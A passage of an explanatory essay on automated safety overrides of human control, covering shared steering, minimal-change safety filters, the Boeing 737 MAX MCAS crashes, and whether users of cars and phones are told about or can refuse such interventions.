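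People's impressions are also an unreliable check on such systems. In *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), users who steered a simulated robot with a keyboard rated one form of assistance as much less safe than direct control, although the collision rates were similar. Some noticed that the main system being tested sometimes overrode their commands. These overrides left 2.7% of its runs unfinished.

### Haptic shared control

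In haptic shared control, a motor turns the steering wheel towards the angle the machine has calculated, and the driver feels this through their hands on the same wheel. In *Who's the Boss?* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2020), the motor pushed in proportion to the gap between the wheel's actual angle and the machine's target, with an extra push that built up while the gap persisted. Drivers can yield by relaxing their arms or refuse by tensing them.

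A simplified model shows how this relates to blending. Treat the driver's arms and the motor as two springs with stiffnesses *k*_h and *k*_m, which pull the wheel towards the angles *θ*_h and *θ*_m. Ignoring the forces from the tyres, the wheel settles where the two pulls cancel:

*θ* = (*k*_h·*θ*_h + *k*_m·*θ*_m) / (*k*_h + *k*_m)

This is the blending formula with *a* = *k*_m / (*k*_h + *k*_m). When the driver wants to go straight and the machine's target is 10 degrees, the wheel settles at 5 degrees if the driver's arms and the motor are equally stiff, and at 2 degrees if the arms are four times as stiff as the motor. So haptic shared control is a kind of blending in which the driver sets the weight by tensing or relaxing, and can feel the machine's command at the same time.

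It is hard to choose how strongly the motor should push. Marcano and colleagues write that too little torque has no effect on the driver, while too much can overwhelm them. The machine's chosen path also matters. People usually cut the inside of a bend, so a motor that holds the car to the centre of the lane will push against drivers who are doing nothing wrong. Some of the studies that Marcano and colleagues reviewed found fewer collisions, less effort and better lane-keeping, but in others drivers misread the forces or worked harder.

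Haptic guidance can help modestly in an emergency. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) cites a 2011 experiment by Mulder and Abbink in which drivers had 1.4 seconds to avoid an obstacle. They hit it 15.2% of the time with haptic shared control and 21.2% of the time without it. The main weakness of haptic guidance is that it is a soft protection, so it yields to a driver who persists, even when the driver is wrong.

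### The smallest change that keeps the car safe

A safety filter checks each command and changes it only when it would lead to an unsafe state. Oh and colleagues built one that also makes the smallest change it can. About 30 times a second, it solves this problem:

minimise ‖*u*_human − *u*‖² subject to *Q*(*x*, *u*) ≥ *γV*(*x*)

The symbols have the following meanings.

- *x* is the state of the car and its surroundings. In the racing simulator it consists of 133 numbers, including the car's speed, the slip of its tyres, the shape of the track ahead and the position of the nearest rival.
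- *u*_human is the driver's command and *u* is the command the car will carry out. Each has three parts: steering, accelerator and brake.
- ‖*u*_human − *u*‖² is the size of the change. It adds up the squared differences between the two commands in steering, accelerator and brake.
- *Q*(*x*, *u*) is the smallest safety margin the car will have from now on if it carries out *u* for one time step and a perfect driver then takes over.
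- *V*(*x*) is the highest *Q* that any command could achieve in this state, which is the same *V* that a last-moment filter watches.
- *γ* (gamma) is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. It sets how much of *V* the car has to keep after each step.

Suppose only the brake matters, *u* runs from 0 (no braking) to 1 (full braking), and *Q* = 5 + 5*u*. Full braking gives the highest *Q*, so *V* = 10. With *γ* = 0.7, the filter accepts any command for which *Q* is at least 7, so *u* must be at least 0.4. If a driver brakes at 0.2, *Q* is 6, and the filter raises the braking only to 0.4. If a driver brakes at 0.5, the filter does not change the command. A last-moment filter would not yet act for either driver, because *V* is well above zero. If the driver kept braking too gently, *V* would eventually reach zero and that filter would apply full braking.

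A higher *γ* makes the filter act earlier. Oh and colleagues tried ten values from 0 to 0.9 with a computer driving and found that higher values gave a smoother ride but changed the commands more. They settled on 0.7, which had also felt best when they drove the car themselves. Even at 0.7, the filter lets the car lose up to 30% of *V* in each step, so *V* can fall to less than 3% of its starting value in ten steps, or a third of a second. The filter therefore doesn't intervene when the car has plenty of room, but acts when the car is losing room quickly compared with how much it has left.

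In practice, the filter is also closer to blending than one would expect from the formula. Oh and colleagues first let it search among all possible commands, but the car wasn't safe enough, because the neural network that estimates *Q* makes errors. They then restricted the search to 2,000 commands on a straight line between the driver's command and the fallback program's. Every command on that line is a weighted average of the two, so the filter chooses the smallest sufficient weight *a* for the fallback program's command. In the braking example, the weight is 0.25, because 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.4. As a result, if the car only needs more braking but the fallback program would also steer, the driver gets some of that unneeded steering too.

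Most of the time, the driver of such a car should feel nothing or a slight correction. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) describes a similar, earlier filter that passed on a person's joystick commands almost unchanged until they would have taken the car off the track. But the smallest sufficient change can still be very large. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) describes a test on a full-size electric car in which a professional driver deliberately tried to leave a marked corridor. The filter was active 99% of the time when the car was close to the limit of safety, and 15% of the time when it was in the safest tenth of situations. Near the limit, it often reversed the driver's steering instead of just reducing it, which must be hard for the driver to tell apart from a last-moment takeover.

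The filter's other weakness is that it is guaranteed to keep the car safe only if *Q* is correct, and Oh and colleagues learned *Q* from more than three weeks of simulated driving. If *Q* is too low, the filter corrects drivers who are in no danger, and if it is too high, the filter can fail to prevent a crash.

### A test with 83 drivers

Oh and colleagues compared the minimal-change filter with a last-moment filter in a study of 83 people, most of whom could drive but had never raced. Twenty-nine drove with the minimal-change filter, 29 with the last-moment filter and 25 with neither. Both filters used the same estimate of *Q*, so they differed only in how they acted on it. Each participant drove around a simulated Silverstone circuit against one slower rival in three sessions. The first and third lasted five minutes each, with no assistance. The second lasted ten minutes, with the group's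 filter if it had one. Before the second session, the researchers told everyone only that they might get help from an AI, so that the group without a filter would have the same expectations as the others.

The minimal-change filter acted for more of the driving time (30.3%, compared with 19.7%) but changed commands less (by 0.184 on average, compared with 0.305). On this scale, going from no braking to full braking is a change of 2. The smaller changes are not very surprising, since the filter's formula minimises almost exactly this quantity.

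In the questionnaires, drivers with the minimal-change filter reported feeling significantly more in control than those with the last-moment filter, and found the drive smoother and more satisfying. The last-moment group felt less in control in the second session than in the first. So drivers seem to mind one large intervention more than many small ones, at least when they can see what is happening.

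The minimal-change filter also worked as a safety device. Its group had almost no failures, and left the track significantly less often than the unassisted group. Several other differences were not significant:

- The two filters did not differ significantly in how often drivers left the track or collided with the rival.
- Neither filter's group had significantly fewer collisions than the unassisted group. Oh and colleagues suspect that this is partly because unassisted drivers often tried to overtake in odd places and ran off the track before they could hit anyone.
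- Lap times did not differ significantly between the groups.
- The unassisted drivers felt the most in control and had the smoothest drive on average, but their lead over the minimal-change group was not significant.

The last of these results is too weak to support Oh and colleagues' conclusion that their filter does not compromise the driver's control, because a moderate loss of control could easily go undetected in groups of 25 and 29 people. Their finding that drivers considered the last-moment filter less predictable than no filter also deserves little weight, because answers to the two questions about predictability barely agreed with each other.

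There were some signs of over-reliance. The unassisted drivers got faster each session. Both filter groups were fastest in the second session, then slowed down when the filter was removed and ended up slightly slower than the drivers who had never had one. The differences were not significant, but they are what one would expect if drivers had learned less because they relied on the filter. Ten minutes is also very little time compared with years of driving the same car.

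The study's most important limitation for everyday products is that whenever either filter changed a command, arrows on the screen showed the direction and size of the change. The results therefore describe small overrides that drivers could see. Without the arrows, drivers might have felt even more in control because they noticed fewer of the changes, or less in control because the car kept doing unexplained things.

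### When the driver or the machine is wrong

Oh and colleagues did not deliberately introduce errors into their filters, although the methods should differ most when errors occur. Bhardwaj and colleagues introduced errors by hiding obstacles. Eleven people steered a simulated vehicle at a constant 36 km/h along a track with ten obstacles. In each run, two obstacles were invisible to the driver, two others were invisible to the machine, and both could detect the remaining six. The drivers knew this, but not which obstacles were in each group.

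The experiment compared five modes. In manual mode the driver steered alone, and in automatic mode the machine did. In autopilot mode the machine steered until the driver pressed a button to take over. In active safety mode the driver steered until the machine predicted a collision and took over at the last moment. The fifth mode was haptic shared control. The table shows the share of obstacles the vehicle hit in each mode.

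| Mode | Hidden from the driver | Hidden from the machine | Detectable by both | All obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 100% | Not applicable | 0% | 20% |
| Automatic | Not applicable | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| Autopilot | 6.1% | 1.5% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Active safety | 28.8% | 0% | 1.5% | 6.7% |
| Haptic shared control | 4.5% | 3.0% | 0.5% | 1.8% |

Active safety did worst when the driver had missed a danger, which is the situation it exists for. The motor pushed harder than in the other modes, but participants often refused to let go of the wheel, and either hit the hidden obstacle or barely avoided it. Holding on was reasonable, because a driver who can't see the obstacle can't tell a justified swerve from a false intervention.

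In autopilot mode, the drivers' problem was inattention. When the machine missed an obstacle, they began to swerve an average of 8.3 metres before reaching it, compared with 11.0 metres in active safety mode, where they were already steering. At the speed they were driving, the difference is about a quarter of a second.

The combinations also caused crashes. Alone, neither the drivers nor the machine hit any obstacle they could detect, but together they hit nine of the 594 that both could detect. Haptic shared control still led to far fewer collisions than manual driving. It prevented 63 of the 66 collisions with hidden obstacles and caused three with obstacles that the driver could see. But that result depends on drivers missing one obstacle in five. If the rates stayed the same, haptic shared control would cause more collisions than it prevented once drivers missed fewer than about one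 in 85. That estimate is very rough, because it rests on only three collisions and on a machine that missed a quarter of the obstacles the driver could see. But it shows why an override that looks excellent in a simulator full of hazards could do much less good on an ordinary commute.

Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that haptic shared control gave the best overall performance. The evidence on collisions is weaker than the table suggests, because the only significant difference between the three combined modes was that active safety did worse when obstacles were hidden from the driver. The remaining evidence is that drivers made tidier swerves with haptic shared control and started them earlier than with autopilot. Active safety might do better in a car with an electronic steering link, where the motor doesn't have to work against the driver's hands.

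*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment, in which 24 people overtook slower traffic on a simulated two-way road. In every automated run, the machine failed to detect a motorcyclist and steered into their path without warning. In the haptic mode, the driver and the machine both kept acting on the wheel. In the traded mode, even a light turn of the wheel switched the machine's steering off until the driver let go.

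With haptic shared control, drivers reacted sooner, used less peak force and kept more time between themselves and a collision than in the other mode. The two modes did not differ significantly in how much the driver and the machine worked against each other, or in how smooth the drive was. Part of the difference in reaction time may come from the measurement, because the researchers identified the start of a reaction differently in the two modes. They describe their results as preliminary. Drivers who fought the machine more felt that it understood them less, but those who reacted more slowly reported feeling more in control. If that holds up, asking drivers whether they feel in control is a poor way to tell whether they could correct a mistake in time.

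### The argument over sharing

These experiments are relevant to a long-running dispute about whether cars should share control with drivers or trade it. De Winter and colleagues present the dispute as a debate they had been holding in front of students for about ten years. Abbink argues for haptic shared control, de Winter argues for traded control, and Petermeijer looks for common ground.

Abbink argues that traded control turns drivers into supervisors, and people are bad at supervising. They stop watching the road, lose track of what the machine is doing, trust it too much and get out of practice. With a constant force on the wheel, the driver stays involved and can feel when the machine is getting something wrong. His most striking evidence is a 2008 simulator study by Flemisch and colleagues, in which the automation failed silently just before a curve. All the drivers who had handed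 over control drove off the road, while those who had been sharing it stayed on. The results of George and colleagues also support his argument, although Abbink co-wrote that study too.

De Winter replies that a silent failure just before a curve is rare, and that the everyday benefits of sharing control are tiny. In one study on a narrow road, drivers strayed from the centre of the lane by an average of 7.4 centimetres with haptic guidance and 8.7 without. They also drove faster with it, at 113 km/h instead of 106, which probably offset some of the safety gain. Sometimes only one of the two, driver or machine, will be steering to change lanes, and they will then push against each other at the wheel. His main objection is that drivers who share control can still make steering mistakes.

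For emergencies, de Winter relies on *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* (2020). In this simulator study, the automation usually swerved correctly to avoid an obstacle that had stopped in the lane, but in some trials it did nothing or steered into oncoming traffic. Drivers had a disconnected steering wheel in some trials and haptic guidance in others. De Winter supposes that real automation would swerve correctly in 99% of emergencies and into traffic in the other 1%. He then expects 10 collisions per 1,000 emergencies with a disconnected wheel, 55 with strong haptic guidance and 228 with weak guidance. He says that even automation that was right only 75% of the time would crash less by itself than with a driver sharing control.

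Given his other numbers, the claim about 75% can be true of strong guidance only if drivers fail to correct at least 86% of the swerves into traffic. In that case, guidance strong enough to prevent most human errors would leave the driver with little real control when the machine is wrong.

A bigger problem is that de Winter counts only real emergencies. As with false braking, needless swerves could outnumber the emergencies. A driver whose wheel was disconnected could do nothing about a needless swerve into the next lane, while a driver with haptic guidance could hold the car straight, most easily if the guidance was weak. A fair comparison would need the rate of false swerves, which nobody in the debate gives.

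The two also disagree about whether AEB belongs in the debate. Abbink leaves it out because it acts only when people are too slow to, and no driver keeps the accelerator down and trusts it to stop the car. De Winter accuses him of removing the best counterexample. But Abbink has a good reason to treat AEB separately, since most of his objections are about long periods of supervision. His case for sharing is therefore strongest for systems that steer for minutes at a time, and applies less to momentary safety overrides.

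Petermeijer thinks the choice between traded and shared control depends on how complex the surroundings are. He favours traded control where the machine can reliably assess the situation, and shared control where its limits are unclear. He thinks AEB suits traded control because it is relatively easy to tell that a crash is about to happen, hard braking is the best response, and intervening has few downsides. That seems right for a stationary lorry dead ahead, but less so for a parked car on the outside of a bend with traffic close behind. The argument is weaker for automatic swerving, where a mistake can put the car in front of oncoming traffic. His reasoning therefore implies that a machine should need better evidence to take over the steering than to apply the brakes.

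He also finds little evidence that drivers who keep their hands on the wheel pay attention to the road, and he finds that imperfect automation annoys people whether control is shared or traded. In his own test-track study, automation steered a car uncomfortably close to a parked one. Drivers preferred pushing against the automation, as the shared version allowed, to switching it off by taking over, as in the traded version.

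Research on robots doesn't settle the matter. *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025) compared the two arrangements for people steering a robot remotely and found similar outcomes. In *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026), people who controlled a robot remotely were split between those who preferred no assistance and those who preferred assistance that included a safety filter. They felt less in control when the assistance departed from what they were trying to do.

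The minimal-change filter acts at the same time as the driver, as in shared control, but the driver cannot overpower it by pushing harder, because it changes the command after the driver has given it. It therefore doesn't fit neatly on either side of the debate. When a motor pushes on the steering wheel against the driver, the driver can feel the push and resist it in one movement. With the filter, designers have to decide separately whether to tell the driver that it has acted and whether to provide a way to refuse the change.

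## Whether the user is told

A driver may not notice when a safety filter adds a little braking or reduces steering by a few degrees, so the designers largely decide whether the driver finds out. They can disclose that the override exists, that it is acting now, or why it acted, and they can do any of these without the others.

- Users who know that an override exists can plan around it, look for an off switch or buy another product. They can learn this from a manual, a settings page or a salesperson before anything happens.
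- Users who know that it is acting now can stop fighting a justified override or refuse a false one. They also know that the product isn't broken. They may learn this from a lamp, a sound or the jolt of the brakes, but it has to come at the time.
- Users who know why it acted can remove the cause, for example by wiping mud off a sensor, and can judge whether the override was a mistake. This can usually wait until the danger has passed, and a stored record can help a user who wants to contest the override.

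Knowing that an override exists also makes it easier to recognise. A driver who has never heard of electronic stability control (ESC) may feel one wheel braking on a wet bend and think the car is faulty.

### The case for silence

Electronic stability control (ESC) is the best argument for telling drivers very little. It acts within fractions of a second, before a driver could read a message or decide anything. The driver also has little to decide, because the system helps the car go where the driver is already steering.

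ESC is also very effective. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007), which made ESC compulsory in the United States, estimated that it would prevent 34% of single-vehicle crashes in cars and 59% in sport utility vehicles. It also estimated that ESC would save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year once every light vehicle on American roads had it. In a later study of crash records, NHTSA found that ESC reduced fatal single-vehicle crashes by 55% for cars and 50% for light trucks and vans.

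When the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) examined 28 vehicles with electronic stability control (ESC), all the manufacturers appeared to provide some visual sign that the system was acting, usually a flashing symbol on the instrument panel. Safety groups disagreed about such signals. Consumers Union wanted NHTSA to require both a light and a sound, because its engineers had found that these warnings alerted them early to slippery roads. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety would have allowed a steady lamp but not a flashing one, which it thought might make drivers panic or suspect a fault. Public Citizen thought that drivers didn't need a lamp, and that it might annoy them into turning ESC off.

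The agency had tested this in a driving simulator with a wet road. Drivers with a flashing lamp typically glanced at the instrument panel twice, while those with a steady lamp or none glanced once. These groups did not differ significantly in how often they lost control, left the road or crashed. Drivers who heard a sound without a lamp left the road about twice as often as the others, a difference that was statistically significant for older drivers. They also looked at the panel for about twice as long. Toyota, which used a sound together with a flashing lamp, suggested that these drivers had been searching for something to explain the noise. That seems plausible, but Toyota had no data showing that adding a lamp would solve the problem.

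NHTSA decided neither to require nor to ban a signal telling the driver that ESC is acting. The evidence for this decision is thin. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objected that the relevant part of the study had only 20 participants. The agency defended its sample sizes, but a study that small could miss a fairly large benefit or harm.

The simulator study also provides little evidence on Consumers Union's argument, which was about what drivers do after the skid. A driver who learns that ESC has just saved them may take the next bend more slowly. NHTSA accepted that warning drivers about a slippery road makes sense while they are driving more or less straight. It was already comparing a lamp that flashes during the intervention with one that appears immediately afterwards. The later lamp seems better, since it can't distract the driver from the emergency.

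People also learn to ignore frequent notices. The agency refused to require the "ESC Off" lamp to light up whenever a car reverses, even though ESC need not work in reverse, because drivers would find it a nuisance and might mistake it for a malfunction. A lamp is much easier to justify for an event that happens a few times a year than for one that happens on every trip.

### Do people take more risk when they feel protected?

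Another argument for not telling drivers about a safety system is that they may rely on it and become less careful, which researchers call risk compensation. According to the most extreme version, risk homeostasis theory, people adjust their behaviour until they return to the level of risk they are willing to accept. A safety device would then achieve nothing in the long run unless it also changed that level.

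The best-known test involved Munich taxis with anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking so the driver can steer while braking hard. According to *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, the researchers chose these brakes because they had done well in tests but were still uncommon. They randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without them, collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, and studied the drivers' acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. The taxis with anti-lock brakes crashed about as often as the others. The researchers identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating the brakes' protection in some conditions.

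Random assignment makes this much better evidence than a comparison of people who chose their own cars. But taxi drivers drive all day, so they have more opportunity than most people to learn what their brakes can do. Equal crash rates don't prove compensation, because they could also mean that anti-lock brakes make little difference in the kinds of crashes taxis have in a city. The case for compensation therefore depends mostly on the observations of behaviour.

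American crash data from the 1990s seemed to show a similar pattern. Cars with anti-lock brakes had 24% fewer fatal crashes with other vehicles on wet roads, but 28% more fatal crashes in which a single car ran off the road. NHTSA's researchers cited these figures, from an analysis by Charles Kahane, when they investigated whether drivers had become more reckless.

In *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001) used a laser speed gun and a video camera at several sites in Ohio, then looked up the number plates to find out which cars had anti-lock brakes. Those cars were slightly faster on average at each site, but the difference was not significant. In a second study, *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2* (2002), they lent people instrumented cars for two months, one month with anti-lock brakes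 and one without. They found no significant difference in speed, acceleration, following distance, lane changes or overtaking. By then, an analysis of newer crash data had also found that anti-lock brakes appeared to prevent run-off-road crashes, so there may have been less for compensation to explain.

Other studies have found some compensation, but all have weaknesses.

- Researchers in *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* observed taxis on the way to an airport. Those with anti-lock brakes followed the car in front more closely but did not go faster, possibly because traffic was too dense for drivers to choose their speed. Nobody had randomly assigned these drivers to their cars.
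- *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* used a year of national data from Israel. Cars with the three safety systems it examined had more speeding tickets, but only where there were also parking tickets. This could mean that people who already break rules compensate most, or that cars with parking tickets are simply on the road more.
- Motor Authority describes a study based on 1,307 drivers involved in 614 accidents, which concluded that less vigilant driving offsets the benefits of airbags and anti-lock brakes. Car makers replied that the sample was too small and that their own findings contradicted it.

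Few of these studies directly test the effect of disclosure, because they compare people who have a device with people who don't, regardless of what anyone told them. In the most relevant experiment, which Mazzae and colleagues mention, people who had heard about the benefits of anti-lock brakes and practised with them drove faster and braked later on a closed course than a control group with ordinary brakes and no explanation. The difference could be due to the brakes, the practice or the explanation.

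In a national telephone survey, many American drivers did not know what anti-lock brakes did or even whether their own car had them. This could be why they drove normally, in which case ignorance made them safer in one respect. But drivers also often misinterpreted what they felt through the pedal when the anti-lock brakes were working, and some would have reacted in potentially dangerous ways. For example, a driver who thinks a shuddering pedal means the brakes are failing may ease off when they should press hard.

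For ESC, compensation can't be very large compared with the benefit. The 55% reduction in fatal single-vehicle crashes was measured in drivers on real roads, so it already includes the effect of any extra risks they took. Suppose ESC made drivers reckless enough to have 28% more of these crashes, the worst figure for anti-lock brakes. To reach a net reduction of 55%, ESC would have had to prevent about 65% of them by itself, since 1.28 × 0.35 ≈ 0.45. Recklessness would then have lowered the reduction only from 65% to 55%. The true loss is probably smaller, given how little compensation the road studies found. Compensation is a more serious concern for a device whose benefit is small.

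### Automation surprise

The main argument against silence is that people respond badly when a machine does something they can't explain. Researchers call this automation surprise. It often results from mode confusion, in which the person is wrong about what the machine is set to do. For example, a driver who has switched off adaptive cruise control without noticing may wait for the car to slow down behind a lorry.

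To avoid mode confusion, NHTSA refused to let Porsche use the malfunction symbol as part of its display when a driver had switched ESC off. Drivers would have been unable to tell whether they had turned the system off or it had broken. But the agency let car makers use the same flashing lamp for ESC, traction control and related functions. This ambiguity is less serious because the sensible response is to drive more gently whichever function is acting.

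A notorious case of automation surprise involved an aircraft, the Boeing 737 MAX. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, published the official account in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019).

The Boeing 737 MAX had a system called MCAS, which adjusted the tail to push the nose down when the wings met the air at too steep an angle. It activated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted.

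1. Mechanics had recently installed a replacement sensor on the left side of the aircraft. It was badly calibrated and measured the angle as about 21 degrees too high. MCAS relied on this sensor alone, although there was another on the right side.
2. When the crew retracted the flaps after take-off, MCAS responded to the false reading by pushing the nose down.
3. The captain used a switch on the control wheel to bring the nose back up. This interrupted MCAS, but only for a few seconds. The reading was still wrong, so it pushed the nose down again.
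4. The captain and MCAS repeated this more than 20 times, while the crew also dealt with other false warnings that the bad sensor had set off.
5. The captain handed control to the first officer, who made smaller corrections. The nose dropped further, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew had no reason to know about the system they were fighting. AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019) reports that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly when it malfunctioned. Boeing had assumed, in line with US guidance, that pilots would react within three seconds, but the crew took longer. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* says Boeing had also failed to consider what repeated false activations would be like for pilots. It quotes the investigators'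 finding that the malfunction led to events the crew "did not understand or know how to resolve".

MCAS was refusable but not visible to the pilots of Lion Air 610. The day before, another crew had the same problem in the same aircraft, switched off the motor that moved the tail, and landed safely. But that crew had to work out from the aircraft's behaviour that the switch would help. The Lion Air 610 pilots could feel the nose dropping but could not recognise the cause.

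Secrecy was only part of the problem, though. MCAS also needed a second sensor and a limit on how far it could move the tail. After the crash, Boeing told pilots what to do if the tail moved unexpectedly. Less than five months later, a faulty sensor reading activated MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX. The crew switched off the motor, but at that speed they could not move the tail by hand. All 157 people on board died.

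The comparison with airliners works better for overrides that last or repeat than for automatic emergency braking, where a false jolt is usually over before the driver can diagnose it. When a speed limiter misreads a sign, or lane-keeping pulls towards old road markings, the user has time to respond but needs to know what they are responding to. A car is much easier to bring to safety than an airliner, but consumers are less prepared than airline pilots, who train for failures and have checklists. If two professional pilots failed to identify an undisclosed system in several minutes, most car owners would probably do no better.

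### What people notice without being told

Research on the sense of agency, the feeling that one is causing what happens, suggests that people often won't notice an override on their own, at least when the machine helps them do what they were trying to do.

*Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* describes an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which people pressed the left and right keys to steer a dot into a square on a screen as quickly as possible. In some trials, every key press affected the dot. In others, the computer ignored key presses that would have moved the dot away from the square. People did better with this help and reported feeling more in control, even though fewer of their commands had any effect.

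This override is very simple, but it has the same basic structure as one that blocks a driver's wrong pedal press. The participants seem to have judged their control by whether the dot did what they wanted, not by whether it obeyed their keys. Telling people in advance may not change this much. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) cites a study that found people still credited themselves with the improvement when they knew about the assistance.

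*The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* reviews a simulator study in which the machine corrected the steering only when the car was leaving the road. Drivers felt significantly less in control than when they drove manually, and the review suggests that this was because they could easily detect the correction. A driver may not have realised that the car was about to leave the road, so the correction would seem to contradict what they were doing. Drivers also have much more information than people watching a dot, since they can compare the car's movement with the position of their hands.

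An automatic intervention may feel less intrusive when it matches what the driver already intends. *Deceleration Assistance Mitigated the Trade-off Between Sense of Agency and Driving Performance* (Wen, Yun and colleagues, 2021) reports a simulator experiment in which another car suddenly cut in front of the participants and slowed down. With assistance, the participants' own car began slowing a tenth of a second after the other car cut in, sooner than a person could normally react. Participants had been told to slow down too, so the assistance did what they were about to do anyway. Wen and colleagues conclude that it eased the usual conflict between driving well and feeling in control. The result applies less clearly to ordinary traffic, where a driver may have been planning to change lanes instead.

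These experiments suggest that people notice a machine mainly when it does something they didn't intend. If so, drivers will tend to notice false interventions and overlook many justified ones. An owner could then remember three pointless jolts and none of the skids the car prevented, and conclude that its safety systems are useless. That is a good reason to tell people about successful interventions, and a brief message afterwards would be enough.

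A driver who doesn't notice the help may also overestimate their own skill. A lamp may not prevent this, since the racers in the study by Oh and colleagues showed some signs of over-reliance even when arrows marked every correction. Still, a driver who doesn't know the car intervened has no reason to take the same bend more slowly next time.

Designers also influence what drivers notice by choosing when the system acts. NHTSA points out that the longer ESC waits, the more aggressively it usually has to act, much like the last-moment filter in the racing study. A lamp or message is more necessary when the system acts earlier and more gently, because the driver can no longer rely on feeling the car move.

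### Slower phones and smaller batteries

Most arguments for not telling the user concern emergencies, so they hardly apply to an override that lasts for months. Two cases involving phone batteries show what happens when a company hides such an override and when it announces one.

As an iPhone's battery ages, it becomes less able to supply sudden bursts of power, and the phone may shut down without warning. In 2017, Apple began to slow the processors of some older phones to prevent this. Owners could tell that their phones were slow, but not that Apple had slowed them or that a new battery would help. Some suspected that the company was trying to make them buy new phones.

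In December 2017, users and technology analysts began reporting the slowdown. Fox Business' *Apple Apologizes for iPhone Battery Issue* says that criticism grew after a blog post by John Poole, the founder of Geekbench, a group that tests computer performance. DW's *Apple issues apology for slowing older iPhones* (2017) reports that Apple then admitted deliberately slowing the phones to avoid unexpected shutdowns. In *A Message to Our Customers about iPhone Batteries and Performance* (2017), Apple apologised and denied ever shortening a product's life to encourage upgrades. It cut the price of replacement batteries and promised software that would show the battery's condition.

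That software, released in 2018, let owners turn the slowing off, but it resumed after another unexpected shutdown. In 2020, the French authorities fined Apple €25 million for not telling customers that updates could slow their phones. That year Apple also agreed to pay $113 million to settle an investigation by American states, and up to $500 million to settle a class action.

Apple's slowing of iPhones with worn batteries is a borderline safety override, because a phone that shuts down is usually an inconvenience, though it could be dangerous for someone who needs to call an ambulance. The override may have been a good idea, since many owners would presumably prefer a slower phone to one that suddenly turns off. But an owner who didn't know the reason might spend several hundred dollars on a new phone instead of replacing the battery. Chatbot companies create a similar problem when they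 switch a user to a different model without saying so, because the user notices worse answers without knowing why.

In early 2025 Google released an update for the Pixel 4a that was meant to deal with battery overheating, which could lead to fires, according to Android Authority. In July it released another for the Pixel 6a. According to Google's *Pixel 6a Battery Performance Program* (2025), every Pixel 6a received the update automatically, but it limits only certain phones, and only after their batteries have completed 400 charge cycles. The phone then stores less energy and may charge more slowly. Owners can't refuse the update or switch off the limit, which lasts until someone replaces the battery.

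Google informed users far better than Apple did. It announced the limit in advance, gave the risk of overheating as the reason, and set the phones to display a reminder at 375 charge cycles. Someone who uses a full charge every day would then have 25 days to prepare. Owners could get a free replacement battery in some countries, or choose another form of compensation. But Google doesn't state on its page how much capacity a phone loses, which most owners would probably want to know when deciding whether to keep it.

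The compensation also disadvantaged people who used their phones least. Google advised owners who wanted a new battery to wait until theirs had reached 400 cycles, but it ended the programme on 8 July 2026. An owner whose phone reached 400 cycles a month later would be told clearly why the limit applied, but could no longer get the free battery that would remove it.

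## Whether the user can refuse

Pixel 6a owners learned in advance that Google would limit their batteries, but they could end the limit only by replacing the battery. Most overrides in cars are easier for the driver to refuse. Some forms of refusal work while the car is acting and others only beforehand, and the effort required varies widely.

| Form of refusal | Example | When it works | Main risk |
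|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing through resistance | A steering wheel that pushes back | During the override | Drivers who have missed the danger also push |
| Firm pedal press | Emergency braking | During the override | The driver may have hit the wrong pedal |
| Button | "ESC Off" | Mostly beforehand | Drivers press it in irritation and forget |
| Settings menu | Lane-keeping in most Volvos | Beforehand | Drivers with a good reason may not find it |
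| Off state that resets at each start | Emergency braking under UN rules | For one trip | Drivers with a lasting reason must repeat it |
| None | Volvo's 180 km/h cap | Never | A mistaken override runs its course |

Once an unexpected override has begun, usually only a push or a pedal press is quick enough to refuse it. These actions also reveal more about what the user wants at that moment than a menu setting chosen months earlier. For example, a driver who floors the accelerator while the car is braking probably thinks it shouldn't brake for that particular obstacle.

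### Who should have the last word

Human-centred automation, a school of design that developed around airliners, requires that the person have final authority over the machine. Charles Billings, a NASA researcher, gave the basic reason in the 1990s: pilots are responsible for the safety of the flight and can't meet that responsibility unless they are in command. People may also know about things that no sensor detects, such as an approaching train.

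Toshiyuki Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan argued in 2012 that this can't be a universal rule. They used probability theory to show that a machine should sometimes take control without being asked, because the person has no time to respond.

A simplified version of their argument adds one quantity to the threshold formula for emergency braking. As before, *p* is the probability of danger, *B* the harm that justified braking avoids and *C* the harm that needless braking causes. Let *q* be the probability that the driver, left alone, would deal with a real danger in time. Braking unasked then helps only when the driver would have failed, so it is worthwhile when

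*p*(1 − *q*)*B* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to *p* > *C*/((1 − *q*)*B* + *C*).

With *B* = 100 and *C* = 1, the threshold is about 1% when the driver has no time to respond (*q* = 0). It rises to 50% if the driver would deal with 99 out of 100 real dangers. So the same car should wait if the driver has ten seconds to respond, but act if the driver has only half a second. Inagaki had earlier studied engine failures during take-off, when a pilot may have less than a second to choose between braking and flying, and concluded that neither the pilot nor the computer should always make the final decision.

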